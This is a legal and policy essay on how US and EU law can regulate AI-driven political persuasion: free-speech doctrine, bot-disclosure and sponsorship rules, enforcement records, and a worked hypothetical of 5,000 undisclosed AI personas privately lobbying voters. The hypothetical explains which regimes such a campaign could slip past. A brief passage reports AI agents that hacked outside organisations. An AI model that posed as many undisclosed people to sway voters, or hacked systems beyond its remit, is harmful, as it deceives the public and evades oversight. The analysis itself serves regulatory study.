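The dark-pattern rules that don't depend on falsity mostly apply when a consumer has already chosen to cancel, refuse or leave, and the company makes it hard. An authority can compare the effort of saying yes with the effort of saying no, without needing a theory of what makes persuasion good. Political conversations rarely involve such a choice. A voter who chats with a campaign's bot hasn't said what she wants to believe, so an authority has no stated wish to judge the bot's conduct against, unless she asks it to stop.

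Consumer law also covers only commercial dealings. The Digital Fairness Act binds traders dealing with consumers, and ROSCA binds sellers. A campaign that texts voters about a judge is normally neither a trader nor a seller. The company whose chatbot it uses may well be a trader, but its customer is the campaign, not the voters who receive the texts.

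## Whether free-speech law lets mechanism rules stand

An American legislature that applied rules like the ones Amazon broke to campaigns would be regulating political speech, which the First Amendment protects far more strongly than a checkout page. Supporters of mechanism rules are partly right to expect them to do better in court than the deepfake laws did, but judges also consider whether a rule singles out a topic, and rules about elections usually do.

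### What makes a rule neutral

The leading case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which involved a small church in Arizona that put up signs giving directions to its services. The town sorted signs into 23 categories and let political and ideological signs be larger and stay up longer than directions to an event. Although the town had no apparent hostility toward the church, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the restrictions because they depended on "the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". Such a rule faces strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent and the rule treats both sides of a debate alike.

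Some lower courts took this to mean that a rule is content-based whenever an official has to read a message to apply it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022, text at FindLaw). Austin allowed digital signs on a business's own premises but not digital billboards advertising something elsewhere. An inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied, but only to learn where the advertised thing was, so the Court treated the rule as content-neutral. It noted that it had long allowed limits on solicitation, which nobody can recognise without hearing the words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court on What Counts as a Content-Based Speech Restriction* describes the test as "somewhat fuzzier" after the decision.

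Some rules on persuasive technique could count as content-neutral. A rule about chatbots that ask for money could qualify, even though an inspector must read the chat to find the request. A ban on frightening voters probably couldn't, because the Supreme Court treats a rule aimed at how words affect their audience as a rule about content. It did so in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), striking down a ban on displaying signs near a foreign embassy if they brought that country's government into disrepute.

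The Austin decision counts against election rules. The Court gave political signs "designed to influence the outcome of an election" as an example of a content-based category. The TTPA's definition of political advertising and the AI Act's high-risk class for election systems use similar words. An American copy of either law would therefore single out a topic.

A legislature can keep a mechanism rule from being content-based by leaving the topic out, as Congress mostly did when it banned robocalls to mobile phones. Congress later added an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government, which made the law content-based. Political consultants who wanted to make robocalls challenged the ban in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). The Court struck down the exception but kept the ban, so the consultants still couldn't make the calls.

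Even a neutrally worded rule counts as content-based if the government can justify it only by pointing to what people say. This mattered when Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. The government argued that China could collect data on 170 million American users and that it could secretly alter what they saw. In *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law on the first reason, which it called "content agnostic", and declined to decide whether the second was neutral. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the second reason, because what some people call "covert content manipulation" others call "editorial discretion".

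The justices stressed that their holding was narrow and depended on TikTok's size and on a foreign adversary's control, so it offers limited help against an American campaign. But it suggests that a mechanism rule limiting the use of voters' data is safer if the state defends it as protecting privacy than if the state complains that the ads work too well.

Once a court has classified a rule, it picks a test, and four tests matter here.

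| Test | What the government must show | Where courts use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Rules that single out a topic or message |
| Exacting scrutiny | A substantial link to an important interest, and a reasonably close fit | Disclosure of who funds election messages |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, and no substantial excess of burden on speech | Content-neutral rules |
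| The *Zauderer* test | A factual, uncontroversial notice that reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't too burdensome | Notices in commercial advertising |

### Sponsors and the companies that carry their ads

Sponsorship rules single out elections, yet they have survived court challenges better than other rules on political speech. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) freed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the duty to name the funder of an election ad. They reasoned that disclosure stops nobody from speaking and helps voters judge who is addressing them. For that reason, courts review these duties under exacting scrutiny instead of strict scrutiny.

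The Court had been more protective of a lone pamphleteer. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 over leaflets against a school tax, some of which she had signed only as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court held that she had a right to leave her name off. A volunteer who writes her posts with a free AI model looks much more like McIntyre than like a corporate advertiser. A law closing this gap in sponsorship rules would therefore conflict with the First Amendment, at least when applied to volunteers who don't pose as many people.

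Exacting scrutiny has also become harder to pass. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, partly because the state collected the names from almost every charity and seldom used them. A disclosure archive that few people consult could have the same weakness. Meta's point that only three people had asked for its records in Washington State is therefore more useful as a legal argument than as evidence about voters.

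Duties on companies that carry ads are even more vulnerable. After Russia's interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish the buyer and price of each political ad, and to keep further records for inspectors. Newspapers sued, and in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit called the law "a compendium of traditional First Amendment infirmities". The law singled out campaign speech and made newspapers publish statements they would rather not. The case did not address Maryland's separate duties on ad buyers.

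Wilkinson's court didn't need strict scrutiny to reach this result, because the law failed even exacting scrutiny. *Washington Post Wins Legal Challenge Against Maryland's Political Disclosure Law* (2020), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, explains that the law's methods didn't match its aim of stopping foreign interference. *Breaking News* (2020), a post on a blog about Maryland's appeals courts, objects that none of the plaintiffs wanted to run a political ad. But that is also the problem with the law, because a campaign will accept a label because it wants to be heard, whereas a newspaper or platform that earns little from political ads can stop taking them, as Meta and Google did in Europe.

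The Washington Supreme Court upheld a similar law against Meta's challenge. That decision doesn't strictly conflict with the Fourth Circuit's ruling, which covered only the news outlets that had sued. If the US Supreme Court takes Meta's case, it could decide whether a social media company deserves the same protection as a newspaper.

### Making a machine identify itself

A law that makes operators label their chatbots compels speech, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. The most lenient test for such laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe litigation costs. Requiring a chatbot that sells shoes to state "You are talking to an AI" easily passes this test.

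*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed the test. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court found that this notice was controversial and wasn't about the centres' own services. It also rejected a notice that made unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence. That was a plain fact, but California hadn't shown that people were confused about it, and the notice was long enough to drown out a short ad. A bot label could also fail if the state had no evidence of confusion or required too much text.

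A court might not apply the lenient test to a label on a campaign's chatbot, because *Zauderer* concerned commercial advertising. The state could instead ask for exacting scrutiny, arguing that the label is a kind of election disclosure. Judge Mendez rejected that comparison for California's deepfake labels, but those labels could fill a satirist's screen. One line at the start of a text conversation burdens the speaker much less.

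Legal scholars disagree about how widely a bot law should apply. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) warns that a duty on every bot would go far beyond the political and commercial harms that worry legislators, and would cover bots that entertain or make art, some of which depend on uncertainty about who is speaking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* praises California's SB 1001 for covering only specific deceptions. But *I Smell a Bot*, a student comment in the Houston Law Review, argues that naming elections opens SB 1001 to the charge that it targets political speech, and recommends widening the law's commercial part instead.

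Legislators have to choose between a narrow law that singles out a topic and a broad one that burdens harmless speech, unless they limit the law by setting instead of subject, which is probably their best option. They could require a notice whenever software holds a private conversation with someone who may reasonably take it for a person, whatever they discuss. That would spare most art projects and public joke accounts, and it is close to the bill that failed in California in 2025.

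No court appears to have ruled on a law that makes chatbots identify themselves. The nearest decisions concern other disclosures:

- In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).
- In March 2026 another refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Lawfare expects that the appeal may clarify how courts should test such duties.

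A bot label resembles the second kind more than the first, since whether a speaker is a machine is a much simpler fact than whether an app harms teenagers. But the California ruling came early in the case and depended largely on how little argument X.AI had offered.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If a chatbot's words weren't speech, a state could regulate them like any other product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

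*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI may tell people. Courts are still working out the consequences. In one suit, a widow claims ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack and argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if AI output is speech, it can still create liability, as defamation does. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

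The dispute matters less for campaign chatbots, because judges are unlikely to call their output mere conduct rather than speech. A campaign that gives a chatbot its candidate's positions and tells it to win votes is using a tool to deliver its own opinion, much as it does when it prints a leaflet. It is much less clear how judges would treat an answer that no human chose, from an assistant with no assigned side.

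### Data, volume and design

Vermont once barred pharmacies from selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and barred drug companies from using those records for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Sales representatives had used the records to tailor their pitches to doctors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 because it restricted marketing while leaving others free to use the same records. Vermont had argued that the pitches influenced doctors too much. The Court replied that "fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

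In Sorrell v. IMS Health, the Supreme Court said that the fear that speech might persuade is not a lawful basis for quieting it. That principle is the greatest obstacle to limiting AI persuasion directly in the United States, because a cap on how far a chatbot may move opinion would rest on the same fear. Article 18 of the EU's political advertising regulation (TTPA) would also be vulnerable under US law, since it restricts the use of personal data for political ads but not for many other purposes. The Court suggested that Vermont would have had a better case if it had kept the prescribing records at issue from nearly everyone. A general privacy law that also binds campaigns is therefore safer than a law about political targeting.

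*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) weighs against limits on volume, because it struck down caps on campaign spending on the grounds that they reduce how much a campaign can say. A weekly cap on automated political messages would restrict the amount of speech even more directly. A ban on posing as thousands of people is easier to defend, because the operator could still publish every argument under one name.

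Interface rules have recently produced the most litigation, much of it brought by NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression, like a newspaper editor's choices. It left open whether a feed that responds only to what users do is also protected. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule that hid the number of "likes" from them by default, treating the count as speech.

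Meta, TikTok and Google then individually challenged the feed rules, which require a parent's consent before a platform shows a known minor a feed built on personal data. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to block the rules while the cases proceeded (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies argued that their feeds carry a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Judge Edward Davila replied that the companies choose to predict what users want but don't choose what the predictions will be. Nobody at a platform decides that cats are good when its algorithm shows someone cat videos. By contrast, a platform's ban on hate speech reflects a judgment about what people should say.

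Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacked the distinction, and it is odd that the Constitution would protect a decision to hide a post but not a decision to recommend one. Other judges may not follow Davila, who noted that more evidence could change the result. In December 2025 a judge in Arkansas blocked a much vaguer law against harmful designs, algorithms and features because it covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

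Davila's reasoning would awkwardly give less protection to a company that tunes its system only to hold people's attention than to one that tunes it to change their votes. The companies had cited *Sorrell*, and he agreed that data about an audience can make a message more compelling, but he thought the case didn't help them because their feeds had no message. A chatbot that picks whatever reply will persuade a voter to support its client clearly has one.

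### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights decides necessity largely by proportionality, without first classifying the rule as neutral or content-based. It asks whether the state has good enough reasons and whether the restriction goes too far for its purpose, and it leaves governments some room for judgment.

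British law bans paid political ads on television and radio, whatever their content. The ban kept Animal Defenders International from broadcasting an ad about the treatment of primates, although nobody had shown that the ad was false. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority gave weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined it. They accepted that case-by-case exceptions would invite abuse by wealthy groups, and noted that the campaigners could still use newspapers, leaflets and the internet. The government didn't have to prove that no milder rule would work.

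An American court would almost certainly strike down such a ban, and European governments can't be sure of winning either. The vote was close, and the Strasbourg court had earlier ruled against Switzerland and Norway over similar bans. The court can also rule against the use of falsity rules. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), it found a violation of free expression after Polish judges, using a fast-track election procedure, had made a local candidate correct and apologise for claims in a booklet.

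The equivalent right in the EU's Charter has the same meaning, so a challenge to the TTPA would also depend largely on proportionality. The TTPA's labels should be fairly easy to defend. Its broad definition of political advertising should be much harder to defend, because it burdens charities that pose little danger to elections. *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* argues that judges shouldn't assume that microtargeting is political speech. One purpose of free speech is to let the press hold powerful people to account, and a politician who privately tells each voter something different makes that harder. But that is a weak reason to deny that the messages are speech.

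### Whether these rules silence less

Defenders of mechanism rules usually argue that the rules don't restrict what a message can say. A campaign that names itself and labels its chatbot can still say anything it likes about a judge. American courts review content-neutral rules less strictly for much the same reason, because such rules are less likely to drive particular ideas out of public debate.

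But a law can silence people without mentioning what they say. The justices accepted that, unless TikTok's owner sold it, the TikTok law amounted to a ban on an outlet for 170 million Americans. No deepfake law came close to restricting that much speech. Smaller duties can also harm speech if companies over-comply. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that bot-labelling rules could lead platforms to remove posts by real people, particularly in less powerful communities. A person mistaken for a bot may have to prove that she is human and, as Lamo and Calo point out, give up her anonymity to do it.

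Over-compliance depends more on who must comply than on whether the rule concerns truth. California's deepfake law would have given platforms a reason to remove too much, because they would have risked penalties for leaving a post up and almost nothing for taking it down. Duties on speakers avoid most of this problem, since speakers want their messages to appear, but these duties don't reach speakers who hide their identity.

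Officials can enforce both falsity rules and mechanism rules selectively. Under a falsity rule, an official can favour one party both in choosing cases and in deciding what is true. A rule requiring bots to be labelled mostly removes the second opportunity, and outsiders can check for bias in the first by comparing how many unlabelled bots each side ran with how many the official pursued. That advantage disappears when identifying the mechanism requires judgment, because an official who dislikes a party can call its appeals to fear manipulative as easily as a biased fact-checker can call its claims misleading.

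Enforcement can also intrude on private speech. *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* points out that identifying harmful microtargeting means comparing the data collected from a person with the messages she receives, and that anyone who can see both could use that access for censorship. With chatbots, an inspector would read what voters had confided about their politics and families. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring operators to keep the logs and letting officials open a conversation only with the voter's permission or a court order.

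## The enforcement records compared, with one campaign run through every rule

Several of these rules seem not to have been enforced yet, although worries about selective or intrusive enforcement presuppose that they are. The table gives the enforcement record up to early December 2026. "None found" means that no public sanction has come to light. It isn't evidence of compliance, because the Hungarian advertisers who kept running unlabelled political ads also appear to have gone unpunished under the TTPA.

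| Regime | Property that triggers it | What must be proved | Who enforces it | Time in force | Known sanctions | Largest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political-ad disclaimers | Sponsorship | A paid message didn't name its sponsor, or a seller of ads withheld its records | FEC; state agencies and attorneys general | About 50 years | Many | $24.66 million plus costs (Meta, Washington State) |
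| TTPA | Sponsorship, targeting | A political ad lacked a correct label, or used personal data unlawfully | Several authorities in each country | 14 months in full | None found | None found |
| Bot-disclosure laws | Automation | California: a hidden bot and intent to deceive about the message. EU: no notice where AI wasn't obvious | California's Attorney General; AI Office and national authorities | California 7 years; EU 4 months | None found | None found |
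| Telephone rules on AI voices | Automation | An artificial voice and no consent, or a faked number and intent to harm | FCC, states, people who got the call | 35 years; explicit on AI since 2024 | Several, all over the fake Biden call | $6 million (Kramer, unpaid) |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Technique | Manipulation, material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm | AI Office and national authorities | 22 months; enforcement rules 4 months | None found | None found |
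| DSA | Reach, interface design | Inadequate measures against risks, or a deceptive interface | European Commission for the largest platforms | About 3 years for those platforms | One fine; binding promises | €120 million (X) |
| US dark-pattern law | Technique | Deception, substantial injury, or unclear terms, missing consent or difficult cancellation | FTC and states | 16 years (ROSCA) | Many | $2.5 billion (Amazon) |
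| EU consumer law | Technique, falsity | A blacklisted practice, or one likely to distort decisions | National authorities | 21 years since adoption | Several | At least €1.1 million (Epic) |
| Election-deepfake laws | Falsity | A deceptive depiction, often with knowledge or intent | State officials, candidates | 7 years for the oldest | None found | None found |

Some of these figures overstate how much the rule beside them has been enforced. Meta was penalized for withholding records as a seller of ads, not for hiding its identity. Kramer was fined under the rule on caller numbers, and only about €45 million of X's fine concerned the design of its interface. The figure for EU consumer law is a minimum, because 27 countries enforce the law separately.

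### Why some rules produce sanctions

The regimes differ in many ways, so comparing Amazon's settlement with the TTPA's empty record explains very little. Pairs of cases that are alike in most respects are more useful, although none is a perfect match.

Comparing Amazon with Disney helps test whether it matters that victims lost money. Both American companies made it hard for customers to cancel or opt out, investigators could see the problem by using the service, and neither law required proof of injury. Amazon's customers had paid for memberships they didn't want, while Disney's had lost control of their data. Amazon agreed to pay about 900 times as much. The Disney case covered only California, but the difference in size between California and the United States is far too small to explain that gap.

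Epic Games's penalties follow the same pattern. It paid $245 million in the United States over unwanted charges, but only about €1.1 million in the Netherlands over its sales pressure. The United States has about 19 times as many people as the Netherlands, so the Dutch fine adjusted for population would still be only about €21 million.

Financial loss seems to affect the size of a sanction more than whether one is imposed. Nobody lost money when Meta withheld its records. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) notes that the three dissenting justices thought any actual harm was minimal, yet the penalty stood.

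Having to prove harm is less of an obstacle than it seems, at least when the harm is a charge on a bank statement. The FTC had to allege substantial injury in its case against Epic but not in its ROSCA case against Amazon, and it got a large settlement both times. Changed votes are much harder to count. The cleanest test would compare the AI Act's ban on manipulation, which requires harm, with its duty to disclose chatbots, which doesn't, because the same authorities enforce both.

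We can't conclude anything from that comparison yet. The AI Act's provisions on fines have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the rules for enforcing the bans start to apply. When the report came out in May, countries were still designating their authorities, and their representatives said they had too few concrete cases to judge whether the bans worked. The lack of fines before August 2026 is therefore even weaker evidence of failure than the Future of Privacy Forum's dates suggest.

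Harm can also become an issue after the authority has won a case. Meta points out that the US Supreme Court has agreed, in *Jouppi v. Alaska*, to decide how judges should weigh the gravity of an offence when someone challenges a fine as excessive. A state that needn't prove harm to establish a violation may still need some evidence of harm to keep a large penalty.

The strongest case for a single, working authority comes from comparing the FEC with Washington State, since both enforce disclosure of political money. The FEC's *Selected Cases in which the Civil Penalties are $50,000 or Greater* (2025) covers 45 years. The largest penalty it lists with missing disclaimers among the violations is $300,000, which also covered illegal contributions and misstated accounts. In 2016, three groups together paid $233,000 for failing to disclose who had funded their election ads. Washington's penalty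 against Meta was about 80 times the $300,000 penalty.

Washington also has a harsher law, so its institutions don't fully explain its stronger enforcement. But a harsh law would have done little for the FEC in 2026, when it had no quorum. New commissioners would restore its powers but not its lost experience. Greenwood reports that the agency estimates it lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge through staff departures in the 2026 fiscal year.

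The FCC is a second comparison for the FEC because it also has rules on hidden sponsors. According to the law firm Lerman Senter, the broadcaster Cumulus agreed to pay $540,000 because one New Hampshire radio station had aired issue announcements without adequately naming their sponsor. That is more than the FEC's largest disclaimer entry. Broadcasters have a strong reason to settle because they need licences from the FCC, whereas a political committee can close down after the election.

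European enforcement of the AI Act has the opposite problem, with many authorities but few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the EU unit that evaluates AI models. Regulators also have to divide their attention between manipulation and other risks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Regulators seem to expect slow cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

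Having a single authority doesn't guarantee quick enforcement, though. The European Commission alone supervises the largest platforms' duties to reduce systemic risks, and its Romanian case against TikTok is still open after nearly two years. Cases may move faster when outsiders can see the violation. The Commission had settled a separate case over TikTok's ad archive, which outsiders could search, by December 2025. The Romanian case has the same defendant, law and regulator, but most of its evidence is hidden from outsiders. But the Commission was also slow over TikTok's addictive design, which anyone can see.

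The visibility of a violation probably matters most in small cases that nobody would otherwise investigate. Maryland Matters' *Largest authority line fine in state history levied against 1776 PAC* describes a penalty over texts in a 2022 school-board race that lacked an authority line, which names whoever is responsible for a campaign message. The committee reported spending only $8,579 on each of three candidates in one county, but every voter who got one of these texts had the evidence on her phone. A text from a hidden bot doesn't show that a bot sent it, which may help explain why California's bot law has produced no enforcement cases. The law's intent test would be an obstacle even if every bot were easy to spot.

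These few cases tentatively suggest that lost money best explains the size of sanctions, and that an authority able and willing to act best explains whether there are any. The age of the laws also matters. The cases against Amazon, Meta and Austrian Post took two to seven years, so a TTPA investigation that began on the law's first day might well still be running. California's bot law is seven years old, so newness doesn't explain its enforcement record.

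### Five thousand personas and a tax referendum

Suppose voters are about to decide on a tax on sugary drinks, and a trade group of drinks makers wants them to reject it. The group pays a firm to run 5,000 AI personas on a large social network, each with an invented name, face and local job. The personas write privately to 200,000 voters, about 40 each, ask what worries them and adapt to every reply. Everything they write about the tax is true, but they don't mention the trade group or that they are AI.

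The table assumes that the group runs this campaign once in an American state and once in an EU country.

| Regime | Does it apply? | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Likely sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political-ad disclaimers | Federal rules no; state rules probably | Payments, the contract and the unsigned messages | Trade group, firm, banks; voters have the messages | A fine, from a few thousand dollars to millions depending on the state |
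| TTPA | Yes | The same, plus the data used to choose or persuade voters | Trade group and firm | A fine in theory; no precedent |
| Bot-disclosure laws | California doubtful; EU yes | California: the operator's intentions. EU: a conversation without a notice, and the provider's identity | Firm; voters have the conversations | California none; EU a warning or fine for the provider |
| Telephone rules | No, because nobody uses a voice | None | Nobody | None |
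| AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not, for lack of significant harm | Instructions, logs, tests of the system's effects, proof of harm | Firm | None |
| DSA | Only to the network | Login records, and the network's own risk measures | The network | None for the organisers, who may lose their accounts |
| US dark-pattern law | No, because nobody is buying anything | None | Nobody | None |
| EU consumer law | No, for the same reason | None | Nobody | None |
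| Election-deepfake laws | No, because the messages are text and depict no candidate | None | Nobody | None |

The sponsorship rules are the most serious threat to the American version, as a similar campaign in Washington State shows. In 2013, voters there voted on an initiative to label genetically modified food. Inside Political Law's *Campaign Finance Violation for Unregistered Political Committee Upheld in Washington State* (2020) reports that the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected more than $14 million from its member companies, on top of their ordinary dues, for an account called "Defense of Brands". The association gave over $11 million of this to the campaign against labelling and listed itself as the donor, so voters couldn't see which food companies had paid.

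The state's disclosure commission investigated, and the attorney general sued the day after the commission reported its findings. KNKX's *Washington justices uphold $18 million fine in GMO-labeling case* (2022) reports that the justices upheld the penalty by five votes to four. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, the association then dropped an appeal to the US Supreme Court, paid $6 million to the state and $3 million to nonprofits working on food insecurity, and apologised. Nobody had to decide whether its arguments about labelling were true. Under this precedent, having each persona name the trade group might not protect the drinks makers, because a state may want to know whose money the group is spending.

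The size of an American fine would depend on what counts as one violation. Washington State's maximum is $10,000 per violation, so if the whole campaign counted as one, the fine would be less than many lawyers would charge to defend the group. The maximum would rise to $50 million if each persona counted as a violation and $2 billion if each voter did, though a court would probably find $2 billion excessive. The state's justices have already disagreed about how to count Meta's ads.

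In the EU version, the campaign fits the TTPA's definition well. Bressanelli and Bernardi explain that the definition covers referendums as well as elections, and paid messages spread "by any means". The firm would have to give voters a label and a notice. The social network would not, because nobody paid it to carry the messages, but it would have to deal with reports that the messages were illegal.

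The fine for the missing labels could be small. If the trade group has an annual budget of €10 million, the 6% cap limits its fine to €600,000, which it might accept as a cost of defeating the tax. The rules on personal data are a bigger risk, with fines of up to €20 million even for a small organisation. These rules clearly apply if the firm used personal data to pick the 200,000 voters. If it picked them at random and only adapted to their replies, the authority would first have to show that tailoring a reply counts as targeting.

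A breach of the AI Act's disclosure duty takes the least evidence to prove, since one conversation saved by the voter can show that there was no notice. But the duty falls on whoever provides the system, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). That would normally be the firm, so the trade group could escape liability for the missing notice even though it paid for the campaign. The saved conversation wouldn't identify the firm, but an employee could, and the European Commission says the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

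From December 2027 the personas would also count as high-risk under the AI Act, and the firm would have to build automatic logging into them. Bressanelli and Bernardi note that data-protection authorities will supervise these election systems, as they already supervise political targeting. One authority could then examine both how the system worked and whose data it used, which would make oversight less fragmented than it is now.

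None of the nine regimes would punish the organisers for posing as 5,000 people, which is arguably the worst thing they did. This breaks the network's terms of service, but the penalty is losing accounts. Each voter sees only one persona, a friendly stranger who seems to know a lot about soft drinks. The personas don't post in public or repeat each other's words, so the network may not notice them.

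### Changing one fact at a time

| Change | Rules that drop out or weaken | Rules that start to apply or get stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays: one volunteer runs the personas with a free model | US sponsorship rules, TTPA; the AI Act's disclosure duty becomes uncertain | None |
| The personas disclose that they are AI | Both bot-disclosure laws; Article 5 | None |
| They add a false claim about the tax | None | California's bot law; Article 5 slightly |
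| They promote a drink instead of a vote | US sponsorship rules for elections, TTPA | FTC rules on endorsements and fake reviews; EU consumer law |

Removing the payment does the most to protect the operator, even though the 200,000 voters would get the same messages. The TTPA would exempt a genuine volunteer, but not the trade group's own staff. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, but not the companies that provide the systems. An authority would have to decide whether a volunteer who connects a free model to 5,000 accounts has become a provider.

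Disclosing the AI would remove the easiest case to bring under European law, but the campaign would still not name its sponsor, and the rules on personal data would still apply. The factual arguments would probably persuade about as well as before, but some voters would refuse to chat with a bot, and the personas could no longer pass for 5,000 concerned neighbours.

Adding a false claim to the campaign has a limited effect. Suppose the personas write that the tax covers fruit juice, when the proposal exempts it. The deepfake laws still don't apply, because nobody has faked a picture or recording, and the error makes no difference under the TTPA. California's Attorney General could now argue that the bots hid that they were bots to deceive people about the tax, with a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If 1,000 Californians received the claim and each counted as a separate violation, the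 maximum penalty would be $2.5 million. The state would still have to prove that the operator meant to deceive them, which would be difficult if the model had made a mistake about the exemption.

Much stronger rules would apply if the campaign promoted a product instead of trying to sway a vote. If each persona says it drinks a certain lemonade every day, the FTC can treat each message as a testimonial from someone who doesn't exist. At more than $50,000 for each knowing violation, 5,000 personas could in theory lead to over $250 million in penalties. In Europe, the consumer-law blacklist forbids traders to pose as consumers, so an authority wouldn't have to show that the messages changed anyone's decision.

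Investigators would also find the culprit more easily. A seller has to tell people what to buy, so investigators can start with the company that makes the lemonade. Rejecting a tax benefits every drinks maker, along with shopkeepers and people who like lemonade, and any of them might have paid for the personas.
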